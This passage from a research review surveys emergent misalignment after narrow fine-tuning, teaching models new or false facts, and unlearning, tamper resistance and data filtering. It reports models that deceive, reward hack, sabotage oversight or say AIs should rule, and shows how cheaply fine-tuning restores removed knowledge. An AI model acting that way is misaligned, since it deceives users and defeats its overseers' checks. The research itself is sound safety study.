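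Scoring adds further uncertainty. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* that many studies attributing human-like failings to models claim more than their evidence supports. Domingues and colleagues cite that paper's finding that the same answers can yield substantially different misalignment rates when the judge or cut-off changes. A rate of 20% is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the questions, the judge and the cut-off used.

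### Why the lesson spreads

Training rewards the model only for matching the examples. A model that writes bad code but otherwise behaves well would match them as closely as one that is malicious everywhere, so it is unclear why training so often produces the malicious one.

The leading explanation is that the general trait is easier to reach. During pretraining, a model reads text by all sorts of people and characters, and learns to continue each in kind. Suppose, as a toy example, that the cooking assistant's predictions blend two characters, a careful cook and a sugar fanatic, and that the fanatic has weight q:

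P(adds sugar) = q × 0.9 + (1 − q) × 0.01

With q at 0.001, the assistant adds sugar about 1% of the time. If it is then trained on soup recipes that contain sugar, raising q to 0.9 brings the chance to about 81%, which fits the new recipes well. But q isn't specific to soup, so the assistant now sweetens salads too. To sweeten only soup, it would have to learn to make q high for soup and low for everything else, which is more to learn, and the soup recipes don't require it.

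Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, credit Soligo and colleagues with the argument that broad misalignment is easier to induce than narrow misalignment. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, varied the learning schedule of one narrow fine-tuning run to look for a model that fitted the bad examples equally well but behaved better elsewhere. They found no strong example. This supports the argument only mildly, because such a model could exist where they didn't look.

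Reinforcement learning provides a better argument that the malicious character was already in the model. Wang and colleagues trained o3-mini, an OpenAI model that reasons in writing before it answers, with a scorer that rewarded wrong answers. It too became misaligned in many of the fields they tried. A scorer returns one number per answer, which is far too little information to describe a malicious character from scratch, so the training presumably only had to select an existing one. Some of the model's written reasoning referred to a "bad boy" persona.

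Wang and colleagues also looked for the character inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal signals into features, of which only a few are active at a time. People can guess what a feature stands for by reading the texts that activate it most. From 2.1 million features, the researchers picked the 1,000 whose activity had risen most after training on bad answers. They added each of these features to the original model's signals to see whether it caused misalignment, and subtracted the most promising ones from the misaligned models' signals to see whether this suppressed the misalignment.

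Of the ten features that stood out, the strongest, which the researchers call the toxic persona, responds most to quotations from morally questionable characters. Several others respond to sarcasm. Adding the toxic persona made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it made the fine-tuned models behave better. The increase in its activity also distinguished every misaligned model they examined from every aligned one. Because changing the feature changed the models' behavior, the evidence is stronger than a correlation, but it doesn't establish that one feature is responsible in every model.

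Li and colleagues doubt that it is. Their alternative is ordinary generalisation, in which a model misbehaves most on prompts that resemble its training data. They measured the resemblance inside the model before any fine-tuning:

distance = 1 − cos(x, μ)

Here x is the list of internal signals that a test prompt produces, and μ is the average of those lists over the training prompts. The cosine is 1 when x and μ point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, using 822 test prompts, the fine-tuned models' answers were less evil the further a prompt lay from the training data. The rank correlation averaged −0.73 for the fine-tuned models and −0.07 for the original models, where −1 is a perfect reverse ordering. The −0.73 comes from the best-performing layer of each model, though the pattern appeared in many layers.

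They also found that misalignment depends heavily on format. Rewriting the same content in another format, such as turning medical advice into coding tasks, cut the misalignment rate by about half on average. A supposedly universal direction of misalignment in the internal signals did not carry over between models. In one model trained on bad medical advice, removing its own direction cut misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, but removing the direction taken from a copy trained on insecure code raised them to 15.3%.

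Finally, Li and colleagues compared fine-tuned models with models that had only been prompted to act evil. The prompted models showed no consistent link between evil answers and distance from the training data, with an average correlation of −0.08 over four models, against −0.75 for fine-tuning. They conclude that the persona explanation is wrong. However, results varied widely between models. For one of the four, the correlation was −0.66 with the prompt and −0.65 with fine-tuning, so the two methods gave nearly the same result.

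The two accounts differ less than they seem to. In the toy example, an instruction to be evil raises q for every request, while fine-tuning raises it most for requests similar to the training data. Li and colleagues have good evidence against a complete and uniform change of character, but a character that appears only in some contexts would fit both their results and those of Wang and colleagues.

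### How easily it reverses

Wang and colleagues further trained a GPT-4o model, which had become misaligned through training on insecure code, on good answers. After 120 examples of secure code, its misalignment rate was 0.1%, representing a single ambiguous answer. After the same number of examples of correct health advice, an unrelated field, the rate was 0.5%. If misalignment comes from an increase in a single weight, it makes sense that a little training can reverse it.

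Rao and colleagues initially saw an even quicker recovery. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. The model recovered within 40 safe examples and stayed aligned through the second round of risky advice. Then they noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. Once they made the lengths similar, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and the second round of risky advice made the model misaligned again. This doesn't overturn the OpenAI result, which came from a different model and different data, but it suggests that anyone who reports a quick recovery should check what else differed between the good and bad examples.

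A more serious problem is that further training on harmless conversation may remove misaligned answers only on the usual test questions. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation. The models could then pass the usual tests, but even after all 10,000 examples, they gave misaligned answers when a request contained coding cues, such as an instruction to put the answer in a Python string.

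Diluting the bad data had the same result. GPT-4o fine-tuned on 90% insecure code and 10% good conversation gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time on the plain questions, but 25.0% of the time with the Python format. Even at 20% insecure code, the rate with the format was 22.3%. Wang and colleagues had seen no misalignment below 75% insecure code, but they used their own plain questions, so that threshold reflects the test as much as the model.

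In another experiment, the subject of the prompt triggered misaligned answers. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20% were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were for ordinary food. The model gave no misaligned answers when asked for ideas by a user bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the prompt mentioned a fishing trip instead. A general safety test would probably miss this behavior because it is unlikely to include questions about fishing.

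Measurements inside the model might help with this. Wang and colleagues found that the toxic persona feature became substantially more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, while the model still scored 0% on their questions. But they knew which feature to watch because they had already found it in models that misbehaved openly.

### Does the model want anything?

One could object that these models are only imitating villains. A model can say in one sentence, without any planning, that AIs should rule the world, and the fiction in its training data contains many such statements. Betley and colleagues partly agree. They describe the behavior as diffuse and not directed at a goal, and caution that their questions may not predict how much harm a model could do in practice.

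A model that has an aim, unlike one that is only playing a role, should pursue the same end in many contexts, take steps toward it in a long task, and keep it after further training. Testing for this is more useful than asking the model about its aims, because its answer cannot settle the question. A model could show any of these behaviors without consciousness or desire in the human sense.

The evidence is mixed on whether harmful aims persist across contexts. Training on code does, surprisingly, change a model's answers about marriage and money. But the effect is stronger when the model writes its answer as a Python string. A model with a general aim of harming people would have little reason to pursue it more in that format, so the difference looks more like a learned habit than an aim.

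There is less evidence about what models do than about what they say. Betley and colleagues found that the insecure-code models did markedly worse than the comparison models on Machiavelli, a benchmark that counts ethical violations in social decisions, and were more willing to deceive. Wang and colleagues trained a model that learned to reward hack, getting high scores on real programming problems by cheating. It scored 0% on their main test of misalignment, but it deceived more and sabotaged oversight more often. The usual questions missed this sabotage, which is important because sabotage is an action rather than an answer. But neither result shows a model consistently pursuing one harmful goal through a long series of steps.

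A tendency tied to cues did survive further training in the experiments with 10,000 good examples. Dubiński and colleagues say that Anthropic researchers saw something similar in a 2025 study of reward hacking under realistic training conditions, where the model was still misaligned in certain contexts after later training on human feedback. Such a tendency can persist without any goal behind it.

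Researchers can also train a model toward a particular goal on purpose, unlike in the cases above, where nobody specified the harmful behavior. In March 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a hidden objective into a model and had teams try to discover it. This kind of exercise tests a model's aims more directly than counting nasty answers does, because the researchers know the goal and can check whether the model acts on it. It is also closer to a real audit than the search by Wang and colleagues, who acknowledge that theirs was comparatively easy. They knew what the misbehavior looked like, could produce it at will, and had a copy of the model from just before the training that caused it.

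A model can be dangerous without passing any of these tests. Someone who follows bad medical advice is harmed just as much whether or not the model had a purpose in giving it. The distinction between a habit and a goal matters more for predicting what a model will do next, especially when it works for hours without supervision. Evaluators can look for a habit in situations similar to the training data, where it tends to appear, but a model with a goal could cause harm in situations that look nothing like its training.

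### Models sold as evil

Criminals can also buy chatbots advertised as malicious, of which WormGPT is the best known. Casper and colleagues cite research that identified versions of open-weight models fine-tuned specifically for malicious tasks. A criminal would have little use for a model that has harmful aims of its own, although the advertising suggests one. The insecure-code models typically refused explicit harmful requests and gave bad advice to the user, who here would be the criminal. A fraudster who wants a convincing email needs a model that follows instructions, and a seller can supply one by removing an existing model's refusals, or sometimes just by changing its system prompt.

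## Teaching a model new facts

Teaching a model new facts, rather than just getting it to comply or misbehave, requires training it on text that contains those facts, usually more than a few documents.

The cleanest way to study how a model learns new facts is to use invented subjects, because the model can't have read about them. For example, a researcher could make up a town called Marrowby and write a history of it that includes the sentence "Agnes Tull founded the clock museum in 1907."

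### Stored but out of reach

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) invented 100,000 people and wrote a six-sentence biography of each, with facts such as birthplace and employer. They trained small language models from scratch on the biographies, fine-tuned them on questions and answers about half of the people, and then tested them with the same questions about the other half.

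When each person had only one biography, the models could reproduce the text almost perfectly but answered just 9.7% of the questions correctly. A larger model and more than a thousand passes over the text didn't solve the problem. When each person had five biographies, each with different wording and sentence order, accuracy was 96.6%. Accuracy was 41% when only the wording varied and 70% when only the sentence order varied.

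To find out why, the researchers trained simple classifiers to read each fact from a model's internal signals at different points in a biography. In the models that had seen one version, a classifier could identify the employer only 2% of the time until just before the text mentioned it, when accuracy became nearly perfect. These models had apparently tied the employer to the preceding sentences, which are missing from a question that gives only the person's name. In the models that had seen five varied versions, the classifiers could read almost every fact as soon as the name had appeared.

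Mixing questions into the training from the start can also help a model answer questions about facts that are not restated. When Allen-Zhu and Li did this with questions about half of the people, the models correctly answered 86.6% of the questions about the other half, even though each person had only one biography.

These early results come from models with well under a billion parameters, but restatement also matters in newer work with larger models. In *SPA*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model rewrite 200 Wikipedia passages, then trained the same kind of model on the rewrites. The trained model correctly answered 58.2% of questions about the passages with 5 rewrites per passage and 70.7% with 27.

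A finished model can still learn new facts if the later training restates the facts themselves. Allen-Zhu and Li warned in 2023 that it is often too late to fix badly stored knowledge by fine-tuning. That was true of their models, which had memorised one wording of each fact and were then trained only on questions.

### Recall in one direction

A model that has learned a fact stated in one order may be unable to recall it when asked in the reverse order. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned models on sentences about invented celebrities, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024) reports that when a prompt gave the second half of such a sentence and asked for the first, the right answer was no more likely than a random one.

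The training objective is at least part of the cause. A model trained only to predict the next token is trained to predict the museum from Tull, but not Tull from the museum. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) compared a Llama model with GLM, which has a different training objective. On one reversal test, Llama scored 0% and GLM about 80%. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proved for a simplified model that training on forward statements fills in the block of a weight matrix that is used to answer forward questions, but leaves zeros in the block needed for reversed questions.

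More data doesn't solve the problem, because most facts are rare even in a huge collection of text. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, report that it persists with trillions of training tokens. They trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact, so that "Agnes Tull founded the clock museum in 1907" would also appear as "1907 in museum clock the founded Agnes Tull." Models trained this way did much better on reversal tests.

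Such a fix probably doesn't give the model one unified fact, however. According to *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (2026), models trained this way seem to store each direction as a separate entry. Anyone who wants a model to answer both kinds of question should therefore state the facts both ways, and anyone testing a model should ask both ways. A tester who asks only who founded the museum could wrongly conclude that the model had learned nothing about it.

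### New facts and invented ones

A model hallucinates when it presents something it has made up as fact. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), Gekhman and colleagues varied the share of fine-tuning examples that contained facts the model didn't already know. The model learned those examples much more slowly than ones that matched its existing knowledge, and as it did learn them, its tendency to hallucinate increased linearly. The experiment measured how well the model could still use what it knew before fine-tuning, so a model fine-tuned on Marrowby's history might get worse at the history of real towns.

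*Stick to What You Know* (2026) lists later controlled experiments that confirmed the basic effect in short answers, long texts, and individual claims within instruction data.

One proposed cause is that training a model to answer questions whose answers it doesn't know teaches it to guess. Another, which *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) takes from earlier work, is that the model becomes more likely to give newly learned answers even where they are irrelevant. For example, a model taught that one museum was founded in 1907 might start giving that date for other museums.

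Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, conclude that a main cause of these hallucinations is interference between facts with overlapping meanings. The more a new fact overlaps with stored ones, the more the model forgets. If so, teaching the model about the clock museum should damage its knowledge of other museums more than its knowledge of cheese.

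They also found that self-distillation avoids some of the damage. It penalises the model for drifting from its own earlier predictions, so the model can learn the new facts and keep more of the old ones. Freezing some of the parameters also reduces hallucination, but the model then fails to learn new facts, so this is useful only when the aim is to teach a task. A person who adds knowledge carelessly may therefore end up with a model that answers more questions correctly on one subject but is less reliable on related ones, and a test that covers only the new facts would miss this.

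### Turning a small library into a large one

A model needs hundreds to thousands of varied statements of a fact to learn it, according to *Synthetic continued pretraining* (Yang, Band and colleagues, 2024). Facts on the web tend to recur in many forms, but a specialist document may state a fact only once. The researchers therefore had a language model write more statements of the facts in varied forms. They then trained on this text as in pretraining, by predicting plain text rather than answers to requests.

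The source material was 265 articles and short books, totaling 1.3 million tokens. GPT-4 listed the people, places and ideas in each document, then used the document to write passages about how pairs and triples of them were related. These passages totaled 455 million tokens, 350 times as many as the originals.

The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on this text and tested it, without access to the documents, on 4,609 four-option multiple-choice questions about them. Its accuracy rose from 39.5% to 56.2%. Training on the original documents alone lowered accuracy. Training on simple paraphrases worked so much less well than training on this text that the researchers stopped generating paraphrases at 38 million tokens.

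Accuracy rose log-linearly with the amount of text, which means that each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. Yang and colleagues explain the shape with a simplified model in which knowledge consists of connections between pairs of things:

share known after t rounds of writing ≈ p + C × [1 − Σ μₖ(1 − aₖ)ᵗ]

Here p is the share of connections that the documents state outright, and C is the share that a reader could work out by combining statements. Some connections are harder to reach than others, so the sum runs over types of connection. Type k makes up a share μₖ of the connections, and each round of writing has a chance aₖ of covering any given connection of that type.

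Suppose p is 0.1, C is 0.5, and there is one type, with a chance of 0.01 per round. The share known is then 0.42 after 100 rounds, 0.53 after 200 and 0.60 after 1,000, where it stays. If Marrowby's history says that Tull founded the museum, and elsewhere that the museum is on Mill Street, the rewriting can add that Tull founded a museum on Mill Street, but not why she liked clocks, unless something in the documents implies it.

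*Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, by Lin, Berges and colleagues at Meta (2025), describes a method in which a model proposes study strategies for each document, such as making a timeline or quizzing itself, and then uses them to write training text. The researchers compared Active Reading with simpler methods, using an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and about 4 billion words of generated text for each. They tested the results with two sets of questions, one on obscure facts from Wikipedia and the other on companies' financial filings.

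| What the model received | Wikipedia questions correct | Finance questions correct |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 7% | 6% |
| Training on the documents, repeated | 16% | 10% |
| Training on paraphrases | 26% | 18% |
| Training on questions and answers | 48% | 17% |
| Active Reading, without knowing the kind of test | 63% | 27% |
| Active Reading, knowing the kind of test | 66% | 25% |
| No further training, but the right documents with each question | 66% | 44% |

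The researchers note that any major model will have seen the Wikipedia information several times in pretraining. Some of the very large gain in the Wikipedia column may therefore come from making half-learned facts easier to recall, which is closer to elicitation than to knowledge injection. The gain on the finance questions was much smaller.

Lin and colleagues also found that recall of the original facts fell substantially when they increased the number of Wikipedia documents to 4 and then 16 times as many, although the larger set was still less than 2% of Wikipedia. They recovered the loss by making the training more like pretraining, with far more ordinary text mixed in. The cost of teaching a model a single pamphlet may therefore be a poor guide to the cost of teaching it a whole field. For all of Wikipedia, they generated a trillion tokens. Under the compute rule and chip prices assumed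 earlier, training a model of this size on that much text once costs about $100,000.

Researchers have more recently disagreed about how elaborate the rewriting has to be. Tang and colleagues matched or beat more complicated methods, including Active Reading, with seven fixed rewriting instructions once they generated enough text. In *Synthetic Mixed Training*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that gains from four existing methods levelled off as they added text, even when a much stronger model wrote it. Results from training on a mix of documents and questions with answers kept improving up to 700 million tokens, the most they tried.

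The questions taught the model how to recall facts as well as the facts themselves. Han and colleagues showed this by using questions from an unrelated medical collection, which still helped the model learn from the documents. *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge* (2026) raises the same problem for fine-tuning on questions generally, because a higher score can reflect practice with the answer format as well as new knowledge.

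### What it would cost to teach Marrowby

Suppose the town's history contains 1,000 facts, each taking 25 tokens to state. That makes 25,000 tokens, about as long as a short novella. Suppose also that each fact needs 500 restatements, and that each restatement takes 50 tokens, including the text around it:

1,000 facts × 500 restatements × 50 tokens = 25 million tokens

The training text is then 1,000 times as long as the history. Yang and colleagues used a ratio of 350, and Tang and colleagues went up to about 4,000. Han and colleagues estimated how much text their models needed to do as well as a model that could look things up, and got a ratio of 102 for a model with 14 billion parameters and 813 for one with 1.7 billion. A ratio of 1,000 is therefore fairly cautious for a model with 8 billion parameters. The compute rule gives

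6 × 8 billion × 25 million = 1.2 × 10¹⁸ operations

On the chip assumed earlier, this takes 50 minutes and costs $2.50. Mixing in an equal amount of ordinary text to protect the model's other abilities would double both.

Generating the restatements costs more than training on them. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) puts the price of generating 20 million tokens at about $80 with one commercial model and $16 with a cheaper one. At those rates, Marrowby's 25 million tokens would cost about $100 or $20, which is 40 or 8 times the ideal cost of one training pass.

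The number of restatements is the least certain assumption. With 27 per fact, as in one of the runs by Tang and colleagues, training would cost about 14 cents and writing the restatements between $1 and $5, but the model would probably miss more questions. Allen-Zhu and Li needed only five versions of each biography, but they trained their models on the biographies hundreds of times.

Someone with a short text and a finished model can teach the model the facts in that text. The invented town's history needed no fact-checking, because whatever its author wrote was true. Someone trying to restore real knowledge that a developer had filtered out would first need a correct text.

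### How deeply an implanted fact takes hold

A model that gives an implanted answer, such as "1907", may have learned little more than a phrase. Slocum and colleagues asked whether implanted facts work like the rest of a model's knowledge, a property they call belief depth. They chose false ones so that the new training had to compete with what the model already knew.

The 24 false facts fell into four groups of decreasing plausibility. The first group concerned events after the model's pretraining data ended, such as Indonesia withdrawing an application to join the BRICS group of countries. The second concerned events the model could have read about, such as the golfer Dustin Johnson turning down a move to the LIV tour. The third contained subtle technical errors, such as Roman concrete repairing itself by absorbing methane. The fourth contained blatant errors, such as gravity following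 an inverse cube law.

The researchers' main method was synthetic-document fine-tuning. For each fact, a language model wrote 40,000 documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, as if the fact were true. The researchers then trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on these documents, mixed with ordinary web text. For comparison, they tried putting the fact in the model's prompt and directly editing the relevant associations in its weights.

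They then looked for signs of belief in three places. In the first group of tests, for example, they took the false fact that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F and asked the model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. None of these tasks is a direct question about the temperature, but each answer should change if the model really uses the false figure.

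The second group of tests challenged the model on the false fact. The researchers told the model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from first principles, asked it to find the errors in a text that assumed the false fact, and had another model argue with it for four turns. Finally, they trained classifiers on the model's internal signals to see whether it represented the implanted claim more like a true statement or a false one.

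Editing the weights directly did poorly throughout. Facts in the prompt affected the model's answers to indirect questions, but the model often gave them up when challenged. Most of the facts taught through documents held up under both indirect questions and challenges, and some models even tried to persuade their opponent. Having a reasoning model think longer before answering made almost no difference.

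The training worked least well on blatant falsehoods. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but recognised it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. A stricter set of classifiers could also tell most of the implanted falsehoods from true statements, though not the most plausible ones. The classifiers missed all of the facts about later events and three of the five about earlier events that the researchers tested this way.

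For some of these successes, training had little to overcome, because the truth about later events had been surprising and the original model already leaned toward many of the false claims. The scores also depend on another model's judgement and leave out answers too ambiguous to classify. Still, the contrast between teaching a fact and stating it in the prompt is convincing. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) found a similar contrast after training a model to accept facts given in its prompt. This worked better than ordinary prompting, but the beliefs withstood push-back less well than those of 25 models, each trained on 10,000 documents about one fact.

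False beliefs usually began to appear after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens. That is far more text than the 25,000 tokens per fact in the Marrowby example. But Slocum and colleagues were implanting a detailed story about each fact and, in many cases, overwriting something the model had already learned. Marrowby's history doesn't contradict anything the model has learned.

Variety mattered here too. With the number of documents fixed, using more kinds of document greatly improved performance on indirect questions but hardly changed the answers to direct ones. A quiz of direct questions can therefore overstate how well a model has learned a fact. It also mattered whether the documents were consistent and stated the fact plainly, but the apparent authority of the people and institutions in them made no clear difference.

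In early versions, the training also made models sometimes bring up the implanted fact, such as the baking temperature, in answers that had little to do with it. Mixing in ordinary text and changing how the documents were marked reduced this.

### Training compared with looking things up

The alternative to fine-tuning is to give the model the documents when it needs them. In retrieval-augmented generation, a search system finds relevant passages and puts them in the prompt alongside the question. This leaves the weights unchanged and doesn't require writing 500 versions of the same information.

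Marrowby's whole history would fit in the prompt. Reading it takes about two operations per parameter per token, or 2 × 8 billion × 25,000 = 4 × 10¹⁴ operations, which the assumed chip does in one second for about $0.0008. Training costs $22.50 even with the cheaper writing model, and that would pay for 27,000 readings. Retrieving only the relevant page would make each reading cheaper still, so training makes financial sense only if people will ask a great many questions.

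Most earlier comparisons also favoured retrieval on accuracy. *Comparing Knowledge Injection Methods for LLMs in a Low-Resource Regime* (2025) cites one study that found limited learning from questions about recent news, and others in which training helped significantly. In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, the Llama model scored 56.2% with training and 60.4% with retrieval. This was close to the best case for retrieval, because the right article was among the top eight search results for 99.6% of questions.

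The gap has since closed for simple recall. As the table above shows, Active Reading matched a model given the right documents on the Wikipedia questions. On the finance questions, many of which require calculation or reasoning, the model with documents still scored much higher. Han and colleagues beat retrieval in five of six combinations of model and test, but by a small margin. On the collection of articles that Yang and colleagues also used, mixing documents with questions scored 67.0%, less than two points above retrieval.

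Combining training with retrieval usually works best. Yang and colleagues raised their trained model's score to 62.6% by adding retrieval, and Han and colleagues measured an average relative gain of 9.1% over retrieval alone. Presumably the knowledge gained in training helps the model interpret the retrieved passages.

Retrieval has practical advantages that accuracy doesn't measure. When Marrowby elects a new mayor, someone can edit one document. Knowledge in the weights is expensive to update and hard to trace to a source, as *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026) notes. But *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) warns that a model using retrieval will faithfully quote the wrong passage if the search returns it.

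Training is more useful when the documents won't be available later, or when a question requires background that nobody would think to search for. Someone who downloads the trained model's weights also gets the knowledge without needing the documents.

Easy retrieval makes a model harder to assess, because a model that fails a test of memory may pass once it can search. OpenAI therefore included web browsing when it estimated the worst that people could do with gpt-oss.

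### What written facts can't supply

All of these methods need a correct source. Yang and colleagues describe their rewriting as rearranging knowledge rather than creating it, and in their formula the model's knowledge levels off at what follows from the documents. If the documents omit a necessary detail, the restatements will also lack it, unless the model that writes them invents something to fill the gap.

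Wrong sources may be worse than missing ones. The models that Slocum and colleagues trained defended a false baking temperature against a well-argued challenge, and documents with no sign of authority taught the false temperature about as well as authoritative ones. Someone who trains a model on a mixture of good and bad advice and can't tell which is which can't count on the model to do so.

Even a correct text leaves out much of what a skilled person knows. A model can learn from a bread book to say, in any wording, that dough should be kneaded until it feels elastic. A beginner still has to learn what elastic dough feels like, notice when the kitchen is too cold for it to rise, and decide whether to save a failed batch or start again. Bakers learn these things by baking, and often couldn't write them all down. The experiments above scored answers, estimates and code, so they can't show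 whether a model that has learned the book would help a beginner make better bread.

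## Keeping dangerous knowledge out, and what it costs to put back

Because removing refusals is so cheap, some developers try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model as well as training it to refuse. They can train the knowledge out of a finished model, train the model to resist relearning it, or leave the subject out of the pretraining data. Leaving the subject out has lasted longest in tests, though undoing even that seems to cost tens of dollars in computing.

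### Unlearning

Unlearning is training meant to remove knowledge from a finished model. One simple method runs ordinary training backwards on the unwanted subject while continuing it on everything else:

total loss = −(loss on text to forget) + α × (loss on text to keep)

Training lowers the total, so the model gets worse at predicting the text to forget and stays good at predicting other text. The number α sets the balance between these two goals. Another method, RMU, scrambles the model's internal signals when it processes text on the unwanted subject. After either method, the model answers questions on the subject badly, but the knowledge may be gone or just hard to reach.

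Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, devised a test to tell these apart. They begin with a strict definition of removal. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. If it had dated from 1949 instead, a model that had truly lost this fact would have ended up with the same weights, apart from random variation in training. In the terms of information theory, the weights and the answer share no information:

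I(U(θ), Y) = 0

Here Y is the answer, θ is the original model's weights, and U is the unlearning procedure.

It is hard to measure directly whether unlearning removes knowledge from a model's weights or only hides it, so Deeb and Roger approximated this with an attack. They made a model unlearn a set of unrelated facts, such as the years of 20th-century events, then retrained it on four fifths of them and tested it on the rest. The model can't work out the year of one event from the years of others, so any untrained years it could recall again must still have been in the weights.

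They tried this on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with three unlearning methods. Each run retrained the model on 628 facts and tested it on 157 others. The measure was

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

For knowledge from pretraining, the rate was at least 88% with every unlearning method, as long as it had not noticeably damaged the model's other knowledge. For example, if the original model knew 80% of the years, the unlearned one would know at least 70% after retraining. The methods had mostly hidden the facts, and retraining on some facts made the others accessible again.

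Deeb and Roger also fine-tuned the model on invented birthdays and then used unlearning to remove them. Their results suggest that recently taught facts are easier to remove than facts from pretraining. Researchers who test an unlearning method on facts they have just added may therefore overestimate how well it would work on the knowledge that developers want to remove.

*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) compared eight unlearning methods on a similar model, using a four-option multiple-choice test of dual-use biology, which has both legitimate and harmful applications. The original model scored 70%, and guessing would score 25%. Unlearning lowered the scores to between 24% and 32%. The best attack that only changed the model's input raised them to between 27% and 39%, so someone who tested the models only with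 prompts would think unlearning had worked fairly well.

Attacks that changed the weights or internal signals worked much better. The best of them brought seven of the eight models back to between 57% and 71%. Che and colleagues conclude that 16 steps of fine-tuning can undo leading unlearning methods, which makes the computing cost negligible.

### Training a model to resist tampering

The eighth model reached only 36% under the best attack. It had been trained with Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), a method from *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024). During TAR training, a simulated attacker fine-tunes the model, and the trainer then adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would be less effective.

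TAR's developers tested it against up to 26 attacks that varied in computing budget, data and settings, many of which were not used in training. They added some of these attacks after finding that earlier versions of the method failed against them. Developers rarely test their own methods this thoroughly.

In the comparison by Che and colleagues, TAR's durability came at the price of a model that could barely write. On a test of long answers, it scored 0.12 out of 1, compared with 0.78 for the original. Che and colleagues combine the benefit and the damage in one number:

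unlearning score = (drop in dangerous knowledge − drop in usefulness) / (original dangerous knowledge − chance)

The original model scores 0, and a perfect result scores 1. TAR lowered accuracy on the biology test by 0.42, from 0.70 to 0.28, but also lowered a weighted average of three usefulness tests by 0.38. Its score is therefore (0.42 − 0.38) / (0.70 − 0.25), or 0.09. Circuit breaking, which trains the model to divert its internal signals when it processes harmful text, scored highest at 0.96. But that model's accuracy on the biology test rose from 26% to 66% under attack. None of the eight methods durably removed the knowledge while keeping the model useful.

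Che and colleagues tested a model released by TAR's developers as well as their own reimplementation, and reported results for whichever TAR model had the best unlearning score. This makes it less likely that a faulty reimplementation explains the bad result, which is a particular risk with a delicate method.

In December 2024, Xiangyu Qi, Boyi Wei and others re-tested TAR and also found it much less durable than claimed. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that in both re-tests, TAR struggled to withstand fine-tuning and harmed the model's fluency and unrelated abilities. Casper and colleagues cite the December re-test as evidence that such results depend heavily on the attacker's settings. Hossain and colleagues' tests of refusals also showed this dependence.

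Casper and colleagues suggest that running this kind of training for longer, or during pretraining, might work better. They also say it may be impossible to deeply remove some kinds of knowledge from a finished model.

### Filtering the pretraining data

Data filtering removes documents on a dangerous subject before a model is first trained, so an attacker should have less hidden knowledge to bring back. *Deep Ignorance* is the most detailed public test of this in language models. In it, O'Brien and colleagues, mainly from the research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, pretrained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, varying how they filtered the data. They targeted biology knowledge that stands in for information useful in an attack, and the test questions are themselves harmless.

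The filter had two stages. A keyword search passed every document with fewer than two suspicious terms, which was about 92% of them. A small classifier, trained on about 198,000 documents to distinguish dual-use text from ordinary biology and other writing, then checked the rest. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed everything the keywords caught, which was 8.4% of the pretraining documents and inevitably included a lot of harmless text. A weaker version used the classifier for the last 50 billion tokens, where it removed 5.0% of documents instead of 9.4%.

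Filtering cost little compared with training. Under the compute rule and chip price assumed earlier, pretraining one of these models costs about $47,000. The classifier used 0.83% as many operations, which would cost about $400. The whole filtering job occupied 80 chips for a day and a half, or about $8,600 at $3 per chip-hour, but the filtered data can be reused for any number of models.

To measure the effect, O'Brien and colleagues first had to fix the test, because always picking the longest answer on the original version would score 46%. They dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a harder version that doesn't show the model the options but compares the probabilities it assigns to each answer. On this version, the filtered models scored no better than chance. When shown the options, they scored lower than the unfiltered model but higher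 than models with circuit breaking. The researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities.

The researchers then fine-tuned the models for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of text on the filtered biology topics. The filtered models resisted this substantially, and for more than ten times as long as models with the best defences added after pretraining. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text soon undid circuit breaking but had no effect on the filtered models' biology scores. This matters because ordinary users could otherwise restore dangerous knowledge by accident.

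Filtering failed when the prompt contained the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when given the relevant abstract. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences worked against an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

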